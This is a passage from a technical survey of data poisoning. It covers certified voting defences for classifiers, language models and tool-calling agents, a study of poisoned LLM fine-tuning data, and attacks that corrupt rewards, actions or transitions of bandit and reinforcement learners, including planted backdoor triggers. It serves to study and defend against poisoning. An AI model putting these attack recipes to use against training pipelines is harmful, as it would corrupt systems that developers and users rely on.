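| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Road signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly, which is why CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models has no figure. Handwritten digits are simple enough to learn from 20 examples, so splitting the data reduces accuracy only slightly. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, going from 50 models to 250 lowered the accuracy and weakened the certificate.

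Defenders can reduce this loss of accuracy in two ways. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and use only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way were right 89.0% of the time, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. Defenders can also use a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified number of changes on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on road signs, with no loss of accuracy, just by changing how they cropped and altered the images during training. If their Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, no other kind of defence can beat this approach by more than a constant factor.

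### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate of 70 means that up to 70 changes to the data would not have altered the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If the clean data is misleading, 180 models can make the same mistake, and that mistake gets the same certificate as a correct answer would.

A certificate for one image does not protect other inputs. The same 250 models might split 110 to 100 on the next image, and that prediction would withstand only five changes to the training data. Published figures such as "half the test images" are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each image. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound instead limits the average damage from a single poisoned dataset and does not guarantee anything about a particular input.

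The defender also has to decide whether 70 is enough, and can't tell from the votes how many records are poisoned. A certificate that covers 0.1% of the records gives little assurance to a firm that buys a fifth of them from one supplier.

### Trusted data, records of origin and retraining

Published defences differ in what they assume the defender has. Some assume a trusted clean subset, a small part of the data that the attacker can't have touched. The defender can use it to estimate the class averages without the poison shifting them. This shift defeated the filter on the digits, so even a modest trusted set could help a lot. Other defences assume the defender has examples already marked as normal or suspicious, which makes finding more suspicious ones an ordinary classification task.

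Koh and colleagues warn that a defence built on trusted data is especially vulnerable if the attacker corrupts that data, for instance with clean-label poison that human checkers miss. A trusted set is also a poor test for backdoors because none of its inputs contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can score perfectly on it.

Records of origin list where each record came from and when it arrived. Koh and colleagues mention that a filter can use arrival times. A thousand reviews that arrive in one hour are suspicious even if each reads like a genuine review, and the attacker may find the timing harder to disguise than the wording. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove everything it delivered without having to identify the poisoned records.

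Such records can also strengthen a vote. If the splitting rule sends everything from one source to the same part, that source can change only one vote, however much data it adds. By the same counting argument, the certificate of 70 then covers 70 dishonest sources. But an attacker who can open accounts under many names counts as many sources, and large sources such as Wikipedia would make the parts very unequal in size.

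The third asset is the ability to retrain. Discovering poison after training doesn't help much if the developer can't afford another run. Retraining on a few thousand fine-tuning examples is cheap, but repeating the pretraining of a large language model could cost as much as the original run. The developer also needs to know which data to leave out, so the ability to retrain is more useful to a developer who has kept records of where the data came from.

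### Defences for language-model data

Some filters for language-model data now use another language model to read and judge each record. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ways of filtering or rewriting fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped their attack, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked. However, most of the tests used entirely poisoned datasets. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000.

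An attacker who controls only a small share of the data may therefore get little from this method. The result is more worrying for someone who fine-tunes on a dataset from a single unknown supplier. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected the attack, though less well when the planted behaviour needed a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these audits with records of where the data came from and checks on the dataset as a whole.

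*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) also applies certificates to text generation, by splitting fine-tuning data among many copies of a language model and choosing each token by vote. Each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token does not hold if the attacker can change the second. The certificate for a phrase is therefore the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

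They certify stability, which means that the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often what a user cares about, since two answers can start with different words and both be harmless.

An attacker also needs more poison to break validity. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with 12 for "You", eight for "To" and none for a harmful word. Switching three votes from "You" to "To" makes "To" win. To make the harmful word win outright, the attacker has to switch eight votes, taking some from each of the other two words.

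Ghitu and Wicker's strongest result is for an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, 100 to each, and the copies voted on the tool. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. A vote among 500 models can't be guaranteed to withstand more than 250 changes, so the median vote must have been almost unanimous. But the agent chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.

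Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would bring the time back down but would need much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the agent about six times faster, but the median certificate fell to 163 examples and accuracy fell to 54%.

The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same public model, so if somebody had poisoned that model during pretraining, the copies could all inherit the planted behaviour and vote for it.

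The guarantees were much weaker for preference data, which records which of two answers people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split this data among 20 copies of a model and calculated certificates for up to nine changed records. At nine changes, an improved voting method guaranteed that the first token would not change for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, the guarantee covered only about one token of the answer.

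The vote did better against an actual attack than its certificates guaranteed. The attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen name or topic. Across three models and four topics, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against the vote. The certificate can't explain this, because 10% of the data is far more than nine records and would probably leave some poison in every part. One possible reason is that each copy was trained on only a twentieth as many poisoned records. That would fit the evidence that the number of poisoned records often matters more than their share, but the experiment didn't test it. An attacker who knew about the vote might also do better.

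None of this yet extends to pretraining, because dividing the corpus leaves each model with too little text. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting Souly and colleagues' largest corpus among 500 models would limit each to about 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of text to model size.

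## Poisoning a learner that acts while it learns

A website operator wants to show whichever of two advertisements people click more often. The operator doesn't know the click rates, so has to learn them by showing the advertisements and counting clicks. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options and receives a reward, which here is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Each option has a fixed but unknown average reward, and the learner sees a reward only for the option it picked.

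The learner has to divide its rounds between trying options to learn about them and using the one that looks best. Regret measures how well it does this. It is the expected reward from always picking the best option, minus the expected reward from the learner's actual choices. If two options pay 0.9 and 0.5 on average, every choice of the worse one adds 0.4 to the regret. A good learner's regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, because the learner tries the worse option less and less often.

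*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives click fraud as an example of poisoning in this setting. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it. The advertisement's click rate appears to fall, so the website shows a competitor's instead. The bot doesn't need access to a stored dataset, because it supplies false rewards while the learner is collecting its data.

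### What changes when the learner chooses its own data

A bandit learner's choices determine which rewards it sees next, whereas a spam filter trained on a fixed set of emails gets the same emails whatever it has learned. An attacker who makes an option look bad to a bandit learner therefore also makes it stop collecting evidence about that option. The learner then never collects most of the clean records that could correct its mistake. In the toy supervised learner, a group's clean records continue to count against the poisoned ones.

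| | Learning from a finished dataset | Learning while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the next record | Data that somebody has already collected | The result of the learner's latest choice |
| When the attacker acts | Before training | During training, in response to the learner |
| What the attacker can corrupt | Inputs, labels or whole records | Rewards, observations, actions or the environment itself |
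| Effect of a false belief | Clean records still count against it | The learner may stop collecting contrary evidence |
| Usual unit of the budget | Number or share of records | Total change in rewards, or largest change per step |

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) explains that an attacker can steer a learner that acts while it learns into collecting data only about poor choices, so that it never sees how a good strategy would work. But this learner can also retest an old belief, which a learner with a fixed set of recorded trajectories can't do. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result that the learner with fixed data is strictly harder to protect, at least in a simplified class of environments.

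### Making the worse option look better

Epsilon-greedy, a common bandit learner, usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far, but occasionally picks one at random. Another, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has seldom tried, and picks the highest total. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make either learner choose a bad option in almost every round by changing the rewards by a total amount that grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds.

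Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.9, option B has an average reward of 0.5, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B. Whenever the learner tries A, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A's average reward now seems to be 0.4, so a learner that works well on uncorrupted rewards settles on B. The attacker changes no rewards in the rounds when the learner chooses B.

The attacker needs to corrupt data only when the learner tries A again, which soon becomes rare. If the learner tries A with probability 1/t in round t, the expected number of tries over T rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T, which is roughly the natural logarithm of T.

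| Rounds | Expected tries of A | Attacker's total cost | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3,996 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 7.2 | 399,994 |

The learner loses 0.4 in nearly every round, while the attacker's total change to the rewards hardly grows. The attacker could instead add 0.5 to B's rewards, making B appear to yield 1.0. But it would then have to alter the reward every time the learner chose B, for a total change of almost 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Lowering the better option's rewards requires much less change because the learner reacts by avoiding that option.

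The attacker in this example knows both averages. If it didn't, it might subtract less than the true gap of 0.4, and the attack would fail. Jun and colleagues solved this by having the attacker keep running averages of the rewards, as the learner does. Each time the learner tries an option other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to hold that option's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for chance errors and shrinks as the learner collects more rewards from the target.

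In a simulation with two options whose average rewards differed by 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without an attack. In a similar simulation, a UCB learner under attack chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack. The attacker of the UCB learner did not alter the reward from the first try of each option, so it apparently had to alter just one reward.

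That is the smallest possible attack by number of records, but it is less impressive by size of change. Jun and colleagues placed no limit on how far the attacker could lower a single reward, and the early changes were large. A real system may accept only a click or no click. To make A's click rate look like 0.4 instead of 0.9, the attacker would have to cancel five of every nine clicks, and no single cancelled click could have as much effect as one huge change to a reward. Jun and colleagues say that rewards with fixed limits need a new analysis.

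The attacker also needs access to the rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that in large commercial systems, one program chooses an option, another collects the reward and a third updates the learner. An attacker who can tamper with data passing between these programs sees both the choice and the reward, and can alter the reward before the learner receives it.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) further reduces how much an attacker must change the rewards to control UCB. The total change grows as the square root of log T, where T is the number of rounds. Jun and colleagues had reached that rate only for an attacker who knows T in advance. Zuo also proves the first lower bound on the total change any such attack needs.

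An attacker may be able to change the learner's action instead of the reward. If the learner picks a good option and the attacker secretly replaces it with a poor one, the learner attributes the poor result to the good option. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, showed that this can also make UCB choose a target option very often, even if the attacker doesn't know the average rewards. The attacker only has to change on the order of log T actions over T rounds.

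### Learners designed to tolerate false rewards

Lykouris and colleagues measure an attack by its total corruption, C, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. If the attacker prepares to lower A's reward by 0.5 and raise B's by 0.2, the round adds 0.5 to C, even if the learner then picks B.

Some standard learners are easy to defeat by this measure. Active arm elimination tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any whose average reward is clearly lower than another's. An attacker who corrupts roughly the first log T rounds can make it drop the best option. The learner never tries that option again, so later honest rounds can't correct the mistake.

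Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this learner at different speeds. In each round, one randomly drawn copy makes the choice and learns from the reward. A copy that acts in 1% of the rounds receives about 1% of the corruption, so if C is 100, it faces about 1. The fast copies find a good option quickly but are easier to mislead than the slow ones, so when a slow copy drops an option, the faster copies must drop it too. The idea resembles Gao and colleagues' defence, which trains on a small random sample, except that here the faster copies also help the learner find good options quickly.

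The learner doesn't need to know C in advance. For two options whose averages differ by a gap g, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most:

1/g + 2C/g

The first part is what the learner would lose without an attacker. The second is the loss from corruption, which grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that a learner can't avoid this proportional growth if its regret on honest data grows only as log T.

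Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the bound to:

1/g + 2C

Removing the gap from the second part helps most when the options are nearly equal. With C at 100, the loss from corruption falls from 500 to 200 if the gap is 0.4, and from 20,000 to 200 if the gap is 0.01. With K options, the second part becomes K × C. Gupta and colleagues gave an example in which their learner loses that much, but left open whether another learner could avoid the factor K in general.

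Their learner never drops an option permanently. It works in stages of increasing length. At the end of each stage, it estimates how far each option falls short of the best. In the next stage, it tries the apparently poor options less often, but still gives each of them some rounds. It bases its estimates only on rewards from the stage just finished, so a false reward from the early rounds gradually loses its influence.

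This protection takes many rounds. With two options, a horizon of a million rounds and a 1% allowed chance of failure, the constants in the proof make the first stage last more than 21,000 rounds, split about evenly between the options. Smaller constants might work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover them. The bound also helps little if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the rounds. If C is 10% of T, the 2C term allows an average loss of 0.2 per round however long the learner runs. This resembles the supervised case, where more data doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of it.

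Researchers have extended this work to many other bandit problems, including ones in which several learners cooperate or the feedback shows only which of two options did better. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists these extensions and adds one for cascading bandits, a model of ranked lists such as search results.

### Why it matters who moves first

These guarantees seem to contradict the attack by Jun and colleagues. In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.5, their attacker changes rewards by a total of about 5 over 10,000 rounds, and the learner loses nearly 4,000 in reward. If C were only 5, the corruption part of Gupta and colleagues' bound would be about 10, ignoring constants.

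Part of the explanation is that Jun and colleagues attacked standard learners, but their attacker also has more information. It sees which option the learner picked before deciding whether to change the reward. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the probability of each option but has to fix its changes before the learner picks an option at random.

In round 1,000 of the example, the learner tries A with a probability of one in a thousand. An attacker who must commit beforehand can't wait for that rare try, and can only be sure of spoiling it by lowering A's reward in every round. Each round adds 0.5 to C, so after 10,000 rounds C is 5,000 instead of 5. The results are consistent because Gupta and colleagues' bound gives no protection when C is that large. 2C is then 10,000, which is the most reward a learner could lose in 10,000 rounds.

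An attacker who must commit to its changes before the learner chooses needs more corruption if the learner chooses at random. UCB always picks the option with the highest total, so an attacker who knows the past rewards can work out UCB's next choice and prepare a change for that option alone. Lykouris and colleagues therefore consider deterministic learners unable to withstand such an attacker.

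Randomising its choices does little to protect a learner from an attacker who sees each choice before altering the reward. If the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward for A, the learner receives the same data it would receive if there were no attacker and A's average reward were 0.4. A learner that would correctly settle on B in that case must also settle on B under attack. Kearns and Li used the same kind of argument to prove their limit on malicious errors.

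The learner can still force the attacker to use more corruption by trying A more often. Under the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof, it would try A about 10,600 times in the first stage, and the attacker would need about 5,300 units of corruption. If there were no attacker, though, the extra testing of an inferior option would reduce the learner's reward.

A known limit on the attacker's total corruption also helps the learner. If the limit is 100 and spoiling each try of A takes 0.5, the attacker can spoil only 200 tries, so the learner can keep testing A until the attacker must have reached the limit. Liu and Lai proved a similar result for attackers who replace the learner's actions. If the defender knows an upper bound on the total corruption, the learner's regret is at most of the order of that bound or log T, whichever is larger.

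Which model fits depends on what the attacker can see and control. An attacker who tampers with a system's reward records can usually see which option the learner chose, as in Jun and colleagues' model. Someone running a click-fraud bot can also see the advertisement before deciding whether to click, but controls only the bot's own visits and can't cancel real users' clicks. A competitor who posts fake reviews before the learner chooses is closer to the attacker in Lykouris and colleagues' model.

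### When actions have later consequences

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the bandit problem, the learner's choices affect its later options. The learner is always in some state, such as a robot's position in a building, and its action determines both the immediate reward and the probability of reaching each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the action the learner takes in each state. Under the best policy, the learner may accept a low reward now to reach a state that offers higher rewards later.

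Many learners discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimate Q for each action in each state. The estimate stands for the discounted reward that the learner expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After every step, the learner updates the relevant entry:

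new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α controls how much the latest step counts. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q but sometimes explores by acting at random.

A false reward first changes the estimate for one action in one state. The last part of the formula then carries the error to the states that lead to that state. So a robot that receives false penalties in one room may start to avoid the corridor outside, even though nobody altered a reward in the corridor.

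### Fixed and adaptive reward poisoning

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. The attacker wants the learner to take certain actions in certain states and doesn't care what it does in other states. The attacker knows the environment and the learner's method, and can read the Q-table at every step. The paper scores an attack by the number of steps during which the learner's preferred actions differ from the attacker's, so a lower score means a faster attack. The score doesn't measure how much the attacker changed the rewards.

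If Δ is small enough, no attack of this kind can succeed in the long run. An attacker who adds Δ to every reward raises the estimates by Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ when γ is 0.9. The attacker can therefore raise a bad action's estimate by at most 10Δ and lower a good action's by at most the same amount. If the best action leads the next best by 1 in every state, an attacker with a Δ below 0.05 can't reverse their order, and the learner eventually finds the right policy.

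Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack can succeed if Δ is above (1 + γ)/2 times the largest lead it has to overcome, which is 0.95 in the same example. The proofs don't show whether an attack can succeed when Δ is between 0.05 and 0.95. The researchers suggest protecting learners by designing rewards so that good actions lead bad ones by a wide margin. That works only if the attacker can't make larger changes in the new design.

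A fixed attack follows a rule that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attack also depends on what the learner has learned so far. Under a fixed attack, the learner may take a long time to reach the states the attacker is targeting. Suppose a learner moves along a line and prefers to go right, but the attacker wants to change what it does at the far left. If the learner explores in one step out of ten by picking a direction at random, it moves left in only 5% of its steps. The chance of four such steps in a row is one in 160,000, and each extra state makes that chance 20 times smaller.

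An adaptive attacker can lead the learner to the far end without waiting. It reads the Q-table, falsifies rewards so that moving left looks better, and teaches the learner the wrong action once it arrives. With several target states, the attacker starts with the most distant one and preserves what it has already taught as it moves on to the next. Zhang and colleagues proved that their adaptive attack takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of states, while their bound for fixed attacks grows exponentially. The adaptive result requires a large Δ and few target states.

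In the main example, a line of five states, a fixed attack with Δ at 0.2 left the learner off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with Δ at 1 left it off target for 30.4 steps on average. Adapting explains only part of this difference, because the adaptive attacker could also make changes five times as large.

Fairer comparisons still favour adaptive attacks, but only when Δ is large. When every attack had the same Δ of 2, the time fixed attacks needed grew roughly exponentially as the number of states rose from 3 to 12, while the time adaptive attacks needed grew linearly. When Δ was only 0.1, adaptive attacks on the five-state line did no better than fixed ones, because an attacker who can hardly influence what the learner does next gains little from reading its table.

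Zhang and colleagues also trained a second reinforcement learner to carry out the attack. On its own, it never taught the victim all the target actions, probably because it seldom found the more remote target states. It did much better when it started from the hand-designed adaptive attack. In one task on a 10 × 10 grid, this combination forced the whole target policy on the victim in about 500 steps, half as many as the hand-designed attack alone needed.

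Defences need tests against adaptive attackers too. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers models that learn a new task from a record of past actions and rewards in their input, without changing their weights. In one bandit test, a model trained to resist fixed attacks had an average regret of 14.1 under a fixed attack but 44.6 under an adaptive one. A model trained against adaptive attacks had an average regret of 19.6 under a fixed attack and 21.5 under an adaptive one. A developer who tested both models only against fixed attacks would have judged the first one better.

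### Changing the environment itself

When a company uses reinforcement learning to manage its stock, the learner's state depends on supply and demand. A competitor may not be able to alter the company's recorded profits, which serve as rewards, but could change the transitions between states by placing and cancelling orders. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who change either the rewards or the transitions to force a chosen policy on the learner. The attacker knows the original environment but not the learner's algorithm, and assumes only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

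An attacker who can change rewards without limit can always make the chosen policy the best one, but changing transitions doesn't always work. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. In a test with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues could always find a reward attack, but they could not find a transition attack when the chosen policy had to beat all others by more than 0.85 per step.

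One transition attack that often works is to choose a particularly bad state and make the learner more likely to land there whenever it departs from the attacker's chosen policy. The attacker does not alter the rewards. The learner learns to follow the chosen policy because every other policy leads to worse results in the altered environment.

When the learner is still learning, the attacker can limit its tampering by leaving the target policy's own rewards and transitions unchanged. It then alters data only when the learner departs from that policy, just as Jun and colleagues' attacker alters rewards only when the learner tries the better option. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the number of departures is at most roughly the learner's regret divided by the margin by which the target policy outperforms the others. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the regret grows as the square root of the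 number of steps. Ignoring constants, the learner departs at most 1,000 times in 10,000 steps and at most 10,000 times in a million. The maximum share of departures falls from 10% to 1%, and the average amount of tampering per step falls with it.

An attack that needs only small changes before training can need much larger ones during training. If the attacker alters an environment once and the learner then plans in the altered version, changing the chosen policy's rewards along with those of other policies can reduce the total change needed. But if the learner is still acting, the attacker has to alter the chosen policy's rewards at almost every step, because the learner soon follows that policy nearly all the time. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, the total change these attacks required grew in proportion to time.

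These results describe learners in small environments that the attacker knows completely. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) later covers attackers who can manipulate both rewards and transitions, and again finds that they can force any target policy under mild conditions.

### Backdoors in learned policies

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a policy, activated by a trigger in the learner's observations. *TrojDRL* (2019) claims to present the first training-time backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The attacker adds a trigger to a small percentage of the observations and changes the corresponding rewards. The trigger can then make the trained policy take one particular action or act badly.

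In a supervised backdoor, an attacker who controls the labels can directly specify what an image classifier should output when the trigger is present. Rewards only rate the actions a reinforcement learner takes, so an attacker can't reward the action they want unless the learner tries it while the trigger is present.

*TrojDRL* reports that the attack still works when the attacker can alter only the observations and rewards coming from the environment, not the learner's actions. This access is more realistic for an outsider, who may control a sensor or a simulator but not the training program. Exploration probably helps the attacker, because a learner that sometimes acts at random will eventually take the action the attacker wants and receive the false reward.

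If training takes ten million steps, corrupting even 0.1% of the observations means changing 10,000 of them. An attacker with access to the simulator could make that many changes automatically, but someone who had to place a physical object in front of a robot's camera each time could not.

*SleeperNets* (2024) presents another family of backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. It recommends isolating the training system from attackers and developing ways to detect ongoing attacks. Isolation would make it harder to tamper with a simulator or the training process, but it wouldn't stop false feedback from a user the learner is supposed to learn from.

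### Attackers who don't know the environment

Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker reads the learner's Q-table, and Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows how every action affects the next state. Few outsiders would have either kind of information. An attacker targeting a neural network that drives a simulated robot also can't rely on a short table, because the robot has too many possible states to list.

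*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced an attack for this situation that changes only rewards. The attacker changes the reward for an action according to how close that action is to the one the attacker wants. In experiments where every attack had the same limit on total change, this method did much better than a simpler greedy attack.

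*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) studies an attacker who can change both rewards and records of the next state. The attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm or the probabilities of different outcomes. It watches the learner's steps as they happen and uses them to estimate which small changes would make the target policy look best.

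The attacker alters the transitions by sometimes replacing the true next state with one picked at random from all the states the action could have led to. Suppose an action leads to state X 90% of the time and to state Y 10% of the time. If the attacker does this in half of the records, X appears 70% of the time and Y 30%. The learner then trains on false transition frequencies, although the environment hasn't changed.

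Li and colleagues tested the method in a maze, which is far simpler than most environments where a company would use reinforcement learning. The attacker still needs to know which states can follow each action. Li and colleagues call this a mild assumption because an attacker could learn the possible next states by watching. That is easy enough in a maze, where a step can lead only to a neighbouring square. For a robot whose states are whole camera images, the attacker would have to know which images could plausibly come next.

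The random replacements also limit how far the attacker can mislead the learner. If the attacker replaced every record in the example, X and Y would each appear half the time, so Y could never appear more often than X. To mislead the learner further, the attacker has to use false rewards.

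## Poisoning recorded behaviour and human preferences

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and takes no actions of its own during training. A hospital, for example, can't let a computer try out treatments on patients to learn which ones work, but it can train the computer on records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. Each record is a transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A trajectory is a whole sequence of transitions, such as one patient's course of treatment.

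Poisoning recorded behaviour resembles poisoning supervised learning, because the attacker alters a stored dataset once, before training. Zhang and colleagues studied an adaptive attacker that had to falsify rewards while the learner was acting. They consider a fixed dataset easier to attack because the attacker has all the data at once.

Unlike in supervised learning, a policy's mistakes compound. If poisoning gives a policy a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one such action over 100 steps, and each one may lead to a state that is hard to recover from.

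A policy's decisions also partly determine which situations arise, and the data may cover some of them thinly. Suppose doctors gave a drug in 40% of certain cases and the learned policy gives it in 80%. Giving the drug five times in a row is then 32 (2⁵) times as common under the policy as in the records. A policy can therefore operate mostly in situations with little data, whereas a classifier's inputs usually resemble its training data.

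### Counting transitions or trajectories

The percentage of trajectories an attacker corrupts does not show how much data the attacker changed. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories with 100 transitions each, an attacker who alters one transition in each of ten trajectories corrupts 1% of the trajectories but only 0.01% of the transitions. Replacing ten whole trajectories also corrupts 1% of the trajectories, but it changes 1,000 transitions, a hundred times as many.

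A proof against any ten altered trajectories also covers any ten altered transitions, since these lie in at most ten trajectories. Replacing even one 100-step trajectory can alter 100 transitions, so a proof against only ten altered transitions doesn't cover it.

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) connects the choice between counting trajectories and counting transitions to when the attack happens. If an attacker tampers with a robot's sensor while the robot is collecting data, one false reading can change what the robot does next and so alter the rest of the trajectory. Trajectories are a suitable unit for this attack. An attacker who edits the file afterwards changes only the transitions they edit, so counting transitions makes more sense.

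### Forcing a chosen policy

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an early study of attacks on fixed datasets, assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and knows how the learner works, but can change only the rewards. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a particular policy while changing the rewards as little as possible.

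In their simplest example, a learner in one of two states can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The dataset has four transitions, one for each action in each state. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The attacker swaps the rewards so that moving gives 1 and staying gives 0. The learner then always moves.

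Ma and colleagues proved that such an attack can force any policy on a learner that keeps a table of average rewards and transition frequencies, if the data include every action at least once in every state. The attacker's optimization problem has no false minima, so a computer can find the best solution exactly.

Ma and colleagues measure the attack by squaring the change to each reward, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In a maze, the attack measured 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In a simulation of a vehicle with 400 transitions, the attack measured 0.73 and the original rewards 112.94, so a typical reward of about 5.6 changed by about 0.04. These changes were small, but they were spread throughout the dataset. Ma and colleagues say that an attacker who instead minimises the total size of the changes can leave most records untouched.

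It was also harder to force an arbitrary policy on the vehicle's controller. The controller assumes that costs follow a particular kind of formula, so the attacker can only force policies that would be best under some formula of that kind.

The size of the dataset affects the cost. Let γ be the discount factor and L the largest lead that the attacker has to overturn, including a safety margin. The smallest sufficient sum of changes lies between two limits:

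½ × (1 − γ) × L × (records of the rarest state and action) ≤ total change ≤ ½ × (1 + γ) × L × (all records)

If the dataset becomes ten times larger with the same mix of records, both limits become ten times larger. By contrast, when an attacker corrupts a bandit learner during training, the total corruption needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is because the learner stops choosing the better option, whereas a fixed dataset still contains all the good records of that option.

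The lower limit depends on how many times the rarest combination of state and action appears in the data. If only three of a million records show a particular treatment for a particular condition, γ is 0.9 and L is 2, the lower limit is 0.3. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a very small attack, although it doesn't show that one exists.

An attacker who makes the smallest possible change may leave evidence of the attack. In the two-state example, the forced policy beats the alternative by exactly the attacker's safety margin, which would be unlikely in unpoisoned data. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops a defence against nearly the same attacker, who knows the environment and changes the rewards as little as possible to make the target policy best.

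### Why thin coverage increases the damage

Ma and colleagues attacked a learner with no defence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any learner could do if an attacker inspects the dataset and replaces a share ε of its transitions. They studied environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. In the simplest case, every combination of state and action has its own feature, so d is the number of states times the number of actions. Over a task of H steps, the worst-case loss of reward is at least on the order of:

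d × H × ε

Suppose there are 20 states with five actions each, so d is 100. At least one state-action combination has no more than 1% of the records. If the attacker controls 0.2% of the records and uses them all on that combination, at least 20% of its records are false. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this is enough to raise the combination's average reward from 0.5 to 0.7.

Suppose another action really averages 0.6. The learner can't tell whether the first action's 0.7 average is real or was forged from a true average of 0.5. Whichever action it picks, it loses 0.1 per step in one of the two cases, or 1 over ten steps. A bigger dataset with the same proportions doesn't help. With 500 combinations, the attacker could replace every record of the rarest one.

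Zhang and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features. A classifier that is wrong on a rare 1% of inputs still gets the other 99% right. But a policy chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, so one inflated estimate can lead it to choose the same rare action repeatedly, as in the example.

The contrast holds only for classifiers judged by average accuracy, because Hanneke and colleagues' limit for targeted attacks on supervised learners also grows with the complexity of the task.

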